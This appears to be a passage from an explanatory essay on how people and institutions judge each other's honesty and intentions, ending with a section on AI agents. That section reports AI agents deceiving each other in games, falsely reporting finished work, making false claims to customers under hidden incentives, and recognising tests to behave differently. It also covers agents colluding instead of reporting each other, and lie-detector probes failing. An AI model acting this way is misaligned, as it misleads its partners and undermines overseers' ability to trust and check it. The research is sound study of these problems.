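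GAO recommended that the TSA limit spending on the program, and the Department of Homeland Security disagreed. The TSA later cut the funding and shortened its list of suspicious behaviors to 36. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), the TSA had valid evidence for only eight of them, and 137 of the 178 sources the TSA cited were things like news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Two years later, screeners could still refer passengers who showed signs of stress, fear or deception, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019).

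### Judges and bail

After an arrest in New York City, a judge usually takes only minutes to decide whether to release the person until trial. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions in roughly 750,000 cases with those of an algorithm that used the defendant's current charge, age and past record, but nothing about how the defendant looked or behaved in court.

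The comparison is difficult because nobody knows whether jailed defendants would have come back to court. The researchers used the fact that some judges are stricter than others and that chance largely decides which judge gets which case. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail, until it was jailing as many people as the stricter judges did. Then they compared how many of the released defendants in each group missed court.

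In a simulation, using an algorithm that rated defendants' risk could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those they released failed to appear.

The researchers also trained a program to imitate the judges, and it did better than they did. It followed their usual practice but left out their departures from it in particular cases. Judges might have had good reasons for some departures that the data don't show, such as a defendant's sick child, while others might have come from the judge's mood or the defendant's appearance. On average, the departures seem to have done more harm than good.

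### Working without reading people

Many institutions barely try to judge what people are like. A contract, for example, lets a court decide a dispute by looking at what people wrote and did. In 1952, a Virginia farmer named Zehmer signed a note on the back of a restaurant bill agreeing to sell his farm for $50,000. He later said he had been joking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the state's highest court made him sell, whatever his private intention, because a reasonable person would have taken him seriously.

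Lenders who can't tell which borrowers will repay can also charge all of them enough interest to cover the losses. Suppose a bank makes 100 loans of $500 and ten borrowers never pay anything back. The bank must charge every borrower about 11% to break even. If each borrower leaves collateral that the bank can sell for $300, it needs to charge only about 4.4%. Collateral also gives borrowers a reason to repay, as with the watch that Ben might leave with Anna.

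A credit score sorts borrowers by their past conduct. If it divides 100 borrowers into two halves, one with a 4% default rate and the other with 16%, the bank can break even by charging the first half about 4% and the second about 19%. *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending* (Liran Einav, Mark Jenkins and Jonathan Levin, 2013) examines a car finance company that adopted automated scoring. The company's profits rose by about $1,000 per loan, and the gap between its best and worst dealerships narrowed. This suggests that scoring mostly replaced local judgment that had been good in some places and poor in others.

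Audits replace a judgment about someone's honesty with a check on what they did. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, comparing what officials said they had spent on each road with engineers' estimates of what it should have cost. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced the share of money that went missing by eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to help monitor the projects, which relied more on local knowledge of the people involved, had little effect on average.

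Insurers can get customers to sort themselves by risk. Suppose careful drivers have a 5% chance of an accident each year and careless ones a 25% chance, and an insurer offers $300 off to anyone who agrees to pay the first $2,000 of a claim. That deductible would cost a careful driver $100 a year on average and a careless one $500, so the offer would attract mainly careful drivers. In practice, the sorting may add little to what insurers already know. *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié, 2000) found no sign that young French drivers who bought more cover had more accidents than otherwise similar drivers who bought less.

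### What personal judgment still adds

The best evidence for in-person judgment comes from lending to small firms, which often have no audited accounts and little collateral. Mitchell Petersen and Raghuram Rajan (1994), in *The Benefits of Lending Relationships*, found that American small businesses with closer ties to a lender could borrow more, although their interest rates were hardly lower. Some of what a bank learns about a borrower seems to stay with the loan officer who learned it. Alejandro Drexler and Antoinette Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, found that when loan officers went on leave, their borrowers were less likely to get new loans from the bank and more likely to miss payments.

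Neither study shows that loan officers can read people, since an officer who has dealt with a shopkeeper for years also knows how she has paid her suppliers. Raymond Fisman, Daniel Paravisini and Vikrant Vig (2017) come closer in *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes*, a study of an Indian bank that regularly moved its officers between branches, so that borrowers sometimes had an officer of their own religion or caste and sometimes didn't. Officers lent more to people from their own group and asked for less collateral, which could be favoritism. But they also distinguished more among these borrowers, who repaid better, even after the officer had moved on.

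These officers apparently knew something useful that an outsider didn't, perhaps how to interpret what a borrower said or whom to ask about him. Either way, their advantage depended on shared background, so a bank that relied on it would serve some groups better than others.

### Strangers who could not read each other

Credit cards, car loans, insurance and tax audits would work much as they do now if people's faces, voices and manner gave nothing away, as long as people could still talk, sign their names and keep records. Hardly anyone involved looks at the customer or taxpayer. Bail decisions might improve, and airports could keep their scanners and dogs and drop behavior detection, with no loss that anyone has been able to measure.

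If people couldn't read one another's manner, courts would change less than their traditions suggest. A dispute over an unpaid invoice would come out the same way. Judges would lose some accuracy when a case depends on one person's word, but they have little to begin with, and most of it comes from what witnesses say rather than how they say it. Appeal judges would lose their main reason for deferring to the judge or jury who saw the witness. Employers could keep their tests and structured questions, but a small business that hires after a friendly chat would be guessing.

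The institutions most likely to suffer are those that deal with people who have no records or assets, in matters that are hard to check afterward, such as lending to a new market stall or hiring someone to look after a parent with dementia. Lenders and employers would have to rely on introductions, trial periods and small first steps, which take time. The same is true wherever courts are weak and nobody keeps reliable records, and often for a taxi driver deciding whether to stop at night.

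## Institutions that depend on concealment

Other institutions would suffer if people could read each other too well. Voters, bidders and negotiators need to keep something to themselves, and the law bars voters from revealing it even if they want to.

### The secret ballot

Suppose Ben's employer offers him $100 to vote for a candidate, or threatens to fire him if he doesn't. If the ballot is secret, Ben can agree and then vote as he likes. The employer can't check, so he gains little by paying or threatening. Secrecy protects Ben only if it is compulsory. If he could choose to show his ballot, his employer could demand to see it and treat a refusal as proof of disloyalty. Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a voter who can't prove how he voted is hard to intimidate, because any punishment would be unrelated to his vote.

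The employer could still ask Ben how he voted and watch his face. If the employer were as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's judges, he would disbelieve 47% of the workers who lied and 39% of those who told the truth. Suppose he fires everyone he disbelieves, and losing the job would cost Ben $5,000. Defying the employer and lying about it would then raise Ben's expected loss by only about $400, and the employer would also fire 39% of his loyal workers. If the employer could read Ben perfectly, defying him would raise the loss by the full $5,000. The secret ballot therefore depends on people being bad at detecting lies as well as on the voting booth.

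*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) studies what happened when Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958. Before then, each party printed its own ballot papers, so a voter had to ask for the Socialist ballot to vote Socialist. Many farm workers (*inquilinos*) lived on their landlord's estate under long-term arrangements. Landlords couldn't easily see how hard these workers tried, so in the paper's theory they paid more than the workers could earn elsewhere, which made dismissal a serious threat. Landlords could use the same threat to control the workers' votes at little extra cost, so parties found it cheaper to buy votes from landlords than from voters.

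The 1958 law replaced the party papers with a single official ballot. Between 1957 and 1965, the right-wing parties' share of the vote fell by 30.3 percentage points in municipalities with more inquilinos than the median, and by 16.2 points in the others. In the province of Colchagua, their share fell from 70.2% to 22.5%. The right was losing support everywhere as a new Christian Democratic party grew, so the 14-point difference between the two groups is a better estimate of the effect of secrecy. That estimate is uncertain, because the results weaken when Baland and Robinson allow for separate trends in each province.

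The reform also lowered land prices by about 26% in the areas where these arrangements were most common, according to a follow-up study described in Bellemare's *Land and Politics*. Buyers had apparently been paying for the votes that came with the land.

### Insurance

Insurance depends on nobody knowing who will need it. Suppose Anna and Ben each have $10,000 and learn that one of them will need a $6,400 operation next year, with equal chances of it being either. If they agree to split the bill, each ends up with $6,800. If they don't, one keeps $10,000 and the other has $3,600 left.

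A common way to model dislike of risk is to value money by its square root. The square roots of 10,000 and 3,600 are 100 and 60, which average 80, the square root of 6,400. Facing an even chance of $10,000 or $3,600 alone is therefore as good as having $6,400 for certain. Splitting the bill guarantees each of them $6,800, so it is worth $400 to each. If a test reveals that Ben is the one who will fall ill, Anna no longer has a selfish reason to share. Before the test, each of them would have paid up to $400 to stop anyone from publishing the result.

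The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this argument in general form in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). The paper describes people who trade claims to corn before they know what will happen, and shows that those who dislike risk would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. News that arrives after Anna and Ben have signed their agreement does no harm.

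Hirshleifer also showed that public information is valuable when people can act on it. If an early warning let the sick person have a $2,000 treatment instead of the operation, Anna and Ben would both want the test even though it would end their agreement. Each would then have an equal chance of ending up with $10,000 or $8,000, and both amounts are more than the $6,800 they would get by sharing. *The Two Faces of Information* puts both effects into one model, in which public information helps people protect themselves but makes it harder for them to insure each other.

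If Anna could read Ben's mind, however, she would learn that he had found a lump, but not that he would develop a disease neither of them suspected. Customers would therefore still be able to insure themselves against what nobody knows yet. They could also prove that they drive carefully, which now requires measures such as accepting a deductible. People who already know they are a bad risk would lose out, because they could no longer buy cover at the ordinary price.

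### Prices, bids and penalty kicks

Suppose Ben is selling his car to Anna. It is worth $2,000 to him and $2,600 to her, so any price in between benefits both. If Anna can read Ben and he can't read her, she can offer $2,001 and take nearly all of the $600 gain. Being harder to read than the other party is an advantage, which is why negotiators hide the worst price they would accept.

Sealed-bid auctions also depend on concealment. Suppose Anna and Ben bid for a painting, and each knows only that its value to the other is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000. The standard advice is to bid half of one's own value. If the painting is worth $1,000 to Anna and $800 to Ben, she bids $500, he bids $400, and she wins. If someone leaks Ben's bid to her, she can win with $401, which costs the seller $99. Visible bids would also make it easier for bidders to police an agreement not to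 compete.

In some contests, a player does best by being unpredictable. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, recorded 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football. Most kickers have a side they find easier to aim at. The table shows how often they scored:

| | Keeper goes to kicker's harder side | Keeper goes to kicker's easier side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker aims at harder side** | 58% | 95% |
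| **Kicker aims at easier side** | 93% | 70% |

A penalty kicker who randomly chooses the harder side about 39% of the time can score about 80% of the time whatever the keeper does. The players in the study chose it 40% of the time. If keepers could read kickers' intentions, kickers could score at most 70% of the time, by always aiming at the easier side.

Inspections can also depend on concealment. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) retells a 1950s account of factory managers whose superiors told them to make surprise inspections. The managers phoned the departments beforehand to tell them the time and route.

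### Lost deals and wars

People who conceal their price limits sometimes miss deals that would have helped both sides. Suppose Anna wants to buy Ben's car, and each knows only that it is worth between nothing and $4,000 to the other. Each writes down a price in secret. If Anna's price is at least as high as Ben's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise, Ben keeps the car.

Under this rule, Ben and Anna can each gain by misstating their limits. Ben can raise the midpoint by asking for more than his real limit, and Anna can lower it by offering less than hers. In the best-known solution, Ben asks for two-thirds of the car's value to him plus $1,000, and Anna offers two-thirds of its value to her plus $333. With values of $2,000 and $2,600, he asks for $2,333 and she offers $2,067, so there is no deal. They trade only when the car is worth at least $1,000 more to her than to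 him, which rules out 44% of the trades that would benefit both. The lost trades tend to be less valuable, so Ben and Anna still get 84% of the possible gains on average.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other voluntary rule does better in this case. They also proved that when it is uncertain who values the item more, no such rule can ensure that every worthwhile trade happens unless an outsider adds money. If Anna and Ben could read each other, they would know there was $600 to share, though they might still quarrel over how to share it.

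James Fearon made a similar argument about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two countries dispute territory worth $100 billion, the first would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each $10 billion. The first expects to gain $50 billion by fighting, and the second expects to keep $30 billion. Both would prefer any settlement that gives the first country between $50 billion and $70 billion to war. But if the second country thinks its rival would win only 30% of the time, it will offer at most $40 billion, and the first will fight.

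The stronger country can't solve this by announcing its strength, since a weak one would say the same. Proving its strength can also be dangerous. Fearon's example is Japan in 1904, which could hardly have convinced Russia of its chances without giving away its plan of attack. Wars of this kind would not happen if countries could read each other, but others still could. Fearon also describes countries that fight a rising rival now because the rival can't commit itself not to exploit its strength later, so reading the rival's present intentions would not reassure them.

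### Advisers and committees

Watching people closely can make their decisions worse. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows this with an example, retold here with financial analysts. Half of all companies fail, and half of all analysts are able. Able analysts always spot a company that will fail, but only guess about one that will survive. The other analysts always guess. Nobody, including the analyst, knows which kind he is. If every analyst followed his own evidence, they would be right five times out of eight.

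Suppose Anna sees each forecast and later learns what happened to the company. If she believes that analysts follow their evidence, these are the chances she would give that an analyst is able:

| Forecast | Company fails | Company survives |
|---|---|---|
| "It will fail" | 2 in 3 | 1 in 2 |
| "It will survive" | 0 | 1 in 2 |

Predicting failure never makes an analyst look worse and may make him look better. An analyst whose evidence suggests that the company will survive therefore predicts that it will fail. Anna soon learns to ignore the forecasts, and analysts end up giving the same answer about every company. They are right half the time, and she can't tell which analysts are skilled.

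Anna does better if she sees only whether each forecast was right, just as an investor does better if she sees a fund's returns but not its trades. The analyst can then best impress her by following his evidence. *Costly transparency* adds an exception when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. An expert who wants to be right will choose the most likely answer, even when guarding against an unlikely disaster would be wiser.

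In Prat's example, the problem is that Anna sees the analyst's forecast but not the evidence behind it. If she could read the analyst's mind, she could use the evidence herself and would be right five times out of eight. Being slightly readable can therefore be worse than being opaque or fully transparent.

A real test came at the US Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Most members believed that the staff then erased the tapes, but in October 1993 they learned that written transcripts had survived. The Fed agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay, and members soon assumed that everything they said would become public. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

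*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares meetings of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee before and after the Fed agreed in 1993 to publish their transcripts. In the discussion of interest rate policy, each member spoke 30% more words and cited 45% more numbers afterward, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members seem to have started reading out prepared speeches instead of arguing.

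The economy also changed over these years, so Hansen and colleagues checked whether the change was greater for newer members, who had more of a reputation to make, and found that it was. Newer members asked fewer questions and dissented less in the policy discussion, which suggests conformity. But when the committee reviewed the state of the economy, which members prepare for in advance, the newcomers used more data and covered more topics. They also had more influence on what their colleagues went on to discuss. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication made members better prepared, and that this mattered at least as much as the added conformity.

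Calomiris (2020) is less positive and argues that members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Governors, who work in Washington alongside the chairman, cast 204 of the 373 dissenting votes by governors and regional presidents from 1957 to 1993, but only four of 76 from 1994 to 2013. Hansen and colleagues doubt that private meetings explain their results, which are stronger when they count only the regional presidents. But their study can't measure arguments that nobody recorded, and it doesn't show whether interest-rate decisions improved.

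### Factory workers behind a curtain

Bernstein studied a Chinese mobile phone factory where managers could see every production line from across the floor. He had Chinese-born students take jobs there without telling their co-workers that they were researchers. Workers taught the students faster ways to do each task, and taught them to switch to the official method when a manager, visible by his colored hat, came near. One student judged the workers' way of attaching barcode stickers to be at least four times faster than the approved one.

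Workers earned a flat rate, so they had no financial reason to hide good ideas. They said that explaining a new method to managers took too much time, and that they might get into trouble for breaking the rules. On a return visit, one worker said the line would be more productive inside a curtain. Bernstein then curtained off two randomly chosen lines, each with a day crew and a night crew, and compared these four crews with 28 others for five months.

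Output on the curtained lines rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, or 11%, while the other crews stayed at about 218. The extra attention probably doesn't explain the gain, because the night crews thought the curtain was there for the day shift, and they improved more than the day crews did. Workers said they could now fix small problems themselves, try out ideas and avoid interruptions.

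The experiment covered only four crews in one factory. The curtains hid only the work, because engineers could still follow each line's output by computer. As in Prat's model, the managers did better when they saw only the results. A curtain might do harm where output is difficult to measure or workers want to slack off. It also doesn't help other lines learn a better way of attaching stickers.

### Norms and politeness

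The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued in 1968 that social norms survive partly because most breaches go unseen. People who think nearly everyone pays taxes are more willing to pay their own. If everyone's evasion became public, honest people would feel foolish, and punishing all the evaders would be impractical. A society that exposed every breach would therefore weaken its own rules.

*Managing Social Norms for Persuasive Impact* (Cialdini et al., 2006) provides some evidence for this. The researchers put up signs in an Arizona national park that was losing its petrified wood to souvenir hunters. Visitors stole about 8% of the pieces the researchers had marked when a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, but less than 2% when a sign simply asked them not to take any.

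Ignorance can also protect the people who break rules. Groeber and Rauhut (2009), in *Does ignorance promote norm compliance?*, modeled cases such as tax evasion and doping in sport, where inspectors gain by catching offenders. Inspectors who think cheating is rare make less effort to find it, so cheating becomes safer and more common. The model suggests that Popitz's argument works best where ordinary people enforce a norm among themselves.

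People can be too pessimistic about each other as well. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia supported women working outside the home, but thought that other men didn't. When the researchers told some of the men how much support there really was, those men's wives were more likely to have applied for jobs several months later. Whether openness helps or does harm depends on whether people are better or worse than their neighbors suppose.

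The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended a different kind of concealment in *Concealment and Exposure* (1998). He imagines two writers at a party, one of whom has just published a harsh review of the other's book. Both know this, but they talk about real estate and travel. If they mentioned the review, they would have to argue about it and might stop speaking to each other. Nagel argues that people can share a room, an office or a country without settling everything that divides them.

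This kind of reticence could survive even if people could read each other's minds, since each writer already knows what the other is thinking. They only need to agree not to mention it. The Pacific communities that discourage talk about other people's thoughts seem to have a similar rule.

### The case for openness

The writer David Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that surveillance will spread whether or not people want it, and that the best protection is to let everyone watch everyone else, including the police. If people can see who looks at their records, snoopers risk being caught.

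Norway comes close to a test, because its tax records are public and became easy to search online in 2001. *Taxes on the Internet* (Erlend Bø, Joel Slemrod and Thor Thoresen, 2015) estimated that the change led business owners to report about 3% more income, presumably because neighbors might notice if they lived beyond what they reported. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Ricardo Perez-Truglia, 2020) found that the change widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians. In 2014 the government began notifying people of who had looked up their records, and searches fell by more than four-fifths. Brin's kind of mutual visibility discouraged snooping, but it probably discouraged some useful checking too.

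Pay transparency has had mixed results. David Card, Alexandre Mas and colleagues (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, told a random selection of University of California staff about a website listing their colleagues' salaries. Those who earned less than their peers became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those who earned more became no more satisfied. Morten Bennedsen, Elena Simintzi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, found that a Danish reporting law narrowed the gender pay gap, mainly by slowing the growth of men's pay.

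Openness about pay can also weaken the bargaining position of the workers it is meant to help. If Ben asks for a raise of $1,000 in an office of 50 people who don't discuss pay, agreeing costs his employer $1,000. If everyone can see his salary and demand the same raise, agreeing may cost $50,000, so the employer refuses. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (Zoë Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson, 2023) found that wages fell by about 2% after American states protected workers' right to ask about each other's pay.

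### If everyone could read everyone

If people could read one another better, bargaining would improve the most. Bluffing would no longer make people miss good deals, and countries would fight fewer wars because they disagreed about who was stronger. Employers could trust a worker who claimed to have a better way to do a task, such as attaching stickers, provided they had time to understand it. Tax authorities would catch more evaders, but they would also learn how common evasion is, and honest taxpayers might learn this too.

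Other institutions could adapt. A seller could replace a sealed auction with an open one, as many already do. Insurers could sell cover early in life, before people knew their own risks. Inspectors could choose sites by lot on the morning of a visit, so there would be no earlier plan to read. A penalty taker could toss a coin in private to choose a side, but this would work only if the goalkeeper couldn't read his mind during the run-up.

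The secret ballot would probably fail, because an employer could ask a worker how he voted. Brin might reply that the employer would be readable too, so a court could see that he had fired Ben for his vote. That would protect Ben only if the court was willing to punish the employer. While debating the 1958 law, Chilean politicians openly discussed landlords' control of their workers' votes. The landlords' motives were already known, and the workers still needed a ballot that their landlords couldn't see.

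## How AI agents compare on the same measures

Suppose Anna and Ben each leave the loan to an AI agent, a language model that can send messages and carry out tasks for its owner. Ben's agent asks for $500, and Anna's agent must decide whether to send it. Anna's agent can see the messages, how Ben's agent behaves during the exchange, and perhaps a record of past deals. The company that developed Ben's agent can see far more. It has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, and can read the text the model writes while reasoning. It can also run the model a thousand times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with Ben. Much of the case for calling AI agents transparent concerns what developers can see, but Anna's agent must decide without that access.

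### Statements

AI agents seem to judge each other's honesty about as badly as people judge strangers'. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play 100 games of Werewolf, in which two of the eight players are secretly werewolves and the others try to vote them out. After each statement, the other players judged whether it was deceptive. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 54% for people in Bond and DePaulo's data.

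An accuracy of 52% may be no better than chance. Speakers marked 69% of their own statements as deceptive, and listeners flagged about 56%. A listener who flagged 56% at random would have been right 52% of the time. The study is a rough guide at best, because it relies on speakers to report which of their statements were deceptive, and it gives the number of statements as 7,320 in one place and 324 in another.

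*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, because it used the same judge for games played by people and by language models. The game was Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, correctly named at least one of the two secret mafia members in 59% of the human transcripts and 52% of the machine ones. Guessing would have scored 40% and 38%. The machine players wrote about 110 words per message and the people about six, so the judge had far more text to read in the machine games but still did no better. However, there were only 28 human games and 35 machine games, so the gap could be due to chance, and the models are now old.

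AI agents also break promises to one another. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) examines 20,428 cases, across nine models and six games, in which an agent publicly announced what it would do and then did something else.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) puts four agents in a game with four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and an agent that enters the fourth loses a point. An agent alone with food earns two points, two who share earn one each, and a larger group earns nothing. Only one agent knows which room to avoid. It can get the top score by keeping quiet or by warning the others and agreeing who goes where. Eight leading models each played the informed agent 49 times, with no instruction to deceive. They deceived the other agents in 73% of games, counting silence as deception. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and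 Grok 4.6.

When the informed agent was honest, about half of the agents that it warned questioned the warning. Those that did entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest. The researchers then told every agent that one of them knew the answer, without revealing which. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. Among games with an honest informed agent, the share in which somebody entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%. The agents only needed to know that somebody had the answer, not to become better at reading each other.

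### Plans and promises between partners

Agents also misread each other when they have no reason to lie. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the same software, and the two could message each other at any time. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that added both features. Messages helped them avoid editing the same lines but didn't significantly raise their success rate.

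The researchers read 50 of the failures closely to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check wasn't there. Its partner couldn't see the file, so it had to take the agent's word. The other 26% were communication failures, such as unanswered questions.

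Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones may cooperate better. The benchmark also has no score for pairs of people. Some pairs of agents succeeded with the help of promises specific enough to check or to keep without trust, such as which agent would edit which lines.

### Displays and costly acts

An agent that communicates in text has no face or voice, so its nearest equivalent to a display is its style. Casey and colleagues tried two ways of making an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest: steering, which shifts the model's internal activity in an "honest" direction while it runs, and retraining. The unaltered model deceived in 86% of games, compared with 6% after retraining and 0% under the strongest steering.

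Other agents treated the two honest versions differently. The steered model wrote longer warnings, and only 4% of the agents it played with questioned them. The retrained model wrote one-line warnings, and 37% questioned them. An agent entered the death room in 22% of the retrained model's games and in none of the steered model's. The versions may have differed in other ways, but agents, like people, seem to respond to a manner that has little to do with honesty.

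No one seems to have measured whether an AI agent's sacrifices reveal its intentions, and it is hard to say what would count as a sacrifice for an agent. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, put three models in a simulated economy where each had to earn credits to pay for its own upkeep. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if another instance of the model would get 10,000 credits and the prompt called that instance its "continuation". It almost never accepted when the prompt called the instance a "fork", with the rest of the description unchanged. In a person, accepting death for someone else's benefit would be a very strong signal of intentions, but the model's choice depended on one word, and the credits were simulated.

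A written appeal is an even weaker signal from an agent than from a freelancer, because the agent can produce thousands of them at almost no cost. A deposit, like Ben's watch, would still work because the agent's owner has something to lose.

### Records and incentives

A public record can change how agents behave, but agents may have equally good records for different reasons. When Perrault and Wilder told the models that future partners would see their choices, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more generous. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed, because it was already generous to nearly everyone. Anna's agent might see equally good records from all three and not know which would be less generous if future partners couldn't see their choices.

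The larger problem is that a record has to belong to someone. Ben can move to another city, but he can't become 50 people or change his character overnight. An agent's owner can copy it, retrain it, give it new instructions or start again under a new name. A record that Qwen3.6-27B earned with steering wouldn't show how it behaves without steering, and the other agents in the game couldn't tell which version they were dealing with. Copies can also vouch for each other, as when one seller buys 50 reviews. And because new names are free, honest newcomers face the same trouble as in online markets.

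Copying does have one advantage. If Anna's agent can be sure it faces the same model with the same instructions, then what any copy has done is evidence about all of them, whereas a person's reputation is evidence only about that person.

An agent's incentives are harder to see than a colleague's, because its owner can set its goals in private. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test of 18 models as customer-service agents. The researchers first checked that each model knew what the customer was owed, then gave the model a private business reason to deny it, without telling the model to lie. The customer, also an AI agent, could look up the policy and the case record but not the private instruction. Some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several of the eight kinds of business.

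Knowing the payoffs therefore doesn't help much in predicting how an unknown agent will behave. In Four Bridges, deception rates ranged from 6% to 100% across models with the same payoffs, and telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal substantially changed the behavior of only one model. In this respect, it helps more to know which model the agent is.

### Programs that read each other's code

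An observer can also inspect the program that makes a decision. Open-source game theory studies games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine describes two programs that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even if they play only once and nobody enforces promises.

The first, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the dollar game, two CliqueBots earn $2 each. If Ben replaces his with a program that defects, Anna's CliqueBot reads different code and defects too, so he earns only $1. Neither player can gain by switching. Gauthier's condition is easy to meet here, because CliqueBot always identifies correctly whether the other program is a copy of itself.

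But CliqueBot will defect against a program that behaves identically if that program's code has one extra space. The second program, FairBot, avoids this by cooperating if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other program will cooperate with it. A theorem in logic shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Nobody can exploit FairBot, as long as its system of proof never proves anything false. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) used a proof-checking program to verify the result for a version that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length.

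Language models can predict what simple programs will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It still scored 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognizing famous strategies by name. Models did worse on strategies that make random choices.

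Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other over ten rounds. Before each new round, an agent could read its opponent's last program and see how the games had gone. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first round. After that, the agents mostly adapted to what the opponent had done before. Agents told to deceive sometimes wrote code designed to mislead, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents.

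### Shown, understood and running

Anna's agent can rely on an inspection of Ben's agent only if Ben's agent shows its internals, Anna's agent understands them, and the internals shown are the ones that actually run.

Suppose Ben's agent shows Anna's agent a ten-line program that sends Anna $500 on payday. Anna's agent can read it and work out what it will do. If Ben's agent instead hands over the weights of the model that makes its decisions, it has disclosed just as much, but nobody can tell from those billions of numbers whether the model will repay.

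Researchers have tried to extract this kind of information with probes, small programs trained to recognize signs of lying in a model's internal activity. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight probes, and each failed at least one of three new tests. Many made errors when the model played a character who says false things. Some had learned to detect features that merely tend to accompany the truth. Cues to human lying fail in the same way when researchers try them on new people.

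Readable code doesn't help either if Ben's agent shows one program and runs another. In the dollar game, Ben could show CliqueBot, run a program that always defects, and earn $3. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each player can replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player, the stable outcomes are the same as if the programs could not see each other. So in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players defect. They point out that testing an agent has the same weakness, because an agent that can recognize a test can behave well during it and differently afterward.

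Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games met all three conditions for the programs, since the researchers ran exactly the code that the opponent had read. The games didn't meet them for the language model that wrote the code, because it could write a quite different program for the next round.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Anna's agent will usually know something about Ben's agent, but not everything. Duclaux and colleagues modeled this with eight simple programs. Each program gets probabilities for which of the eight it is facing, rather than the opponent's code. It cooperates if there is a high enough chance, say 80%, that the opponent is one it would want to cooperate with. They varied how much the probabilities revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for the opponent's exact identity, and let the more successful programs spread.

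With the 80% rule, every population ended up defecting at a transparency of 0.47 and cooperating at 0.48. With a 50% rule, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at a transparency of 1.

These numbers measure how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the probabilities remove, whereas the 54% for lies is an accuracy rate. The sharp threshold also depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, the programs still cooperated at high transparency, but there was no single point at which they switched. These are toy programs, much easier to describe than a language model.

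The researchers see this cooperation as a danger because two AI agents assigned to check each other's work can cooperate by not reporting each other. In the model, this collusion becomes easier as agents learn more about each other.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a little like the notes that Ickes's participants made about what they had been thinking, except that the model writes it at the time. It is useful to developers but incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes whether the text gives the model's real reasons from whether a reader can use it to catch bad behavior, two questions that people often treat as one. A model might leave out its motive but still write down enough of its plan for a reader to catch the behavior.

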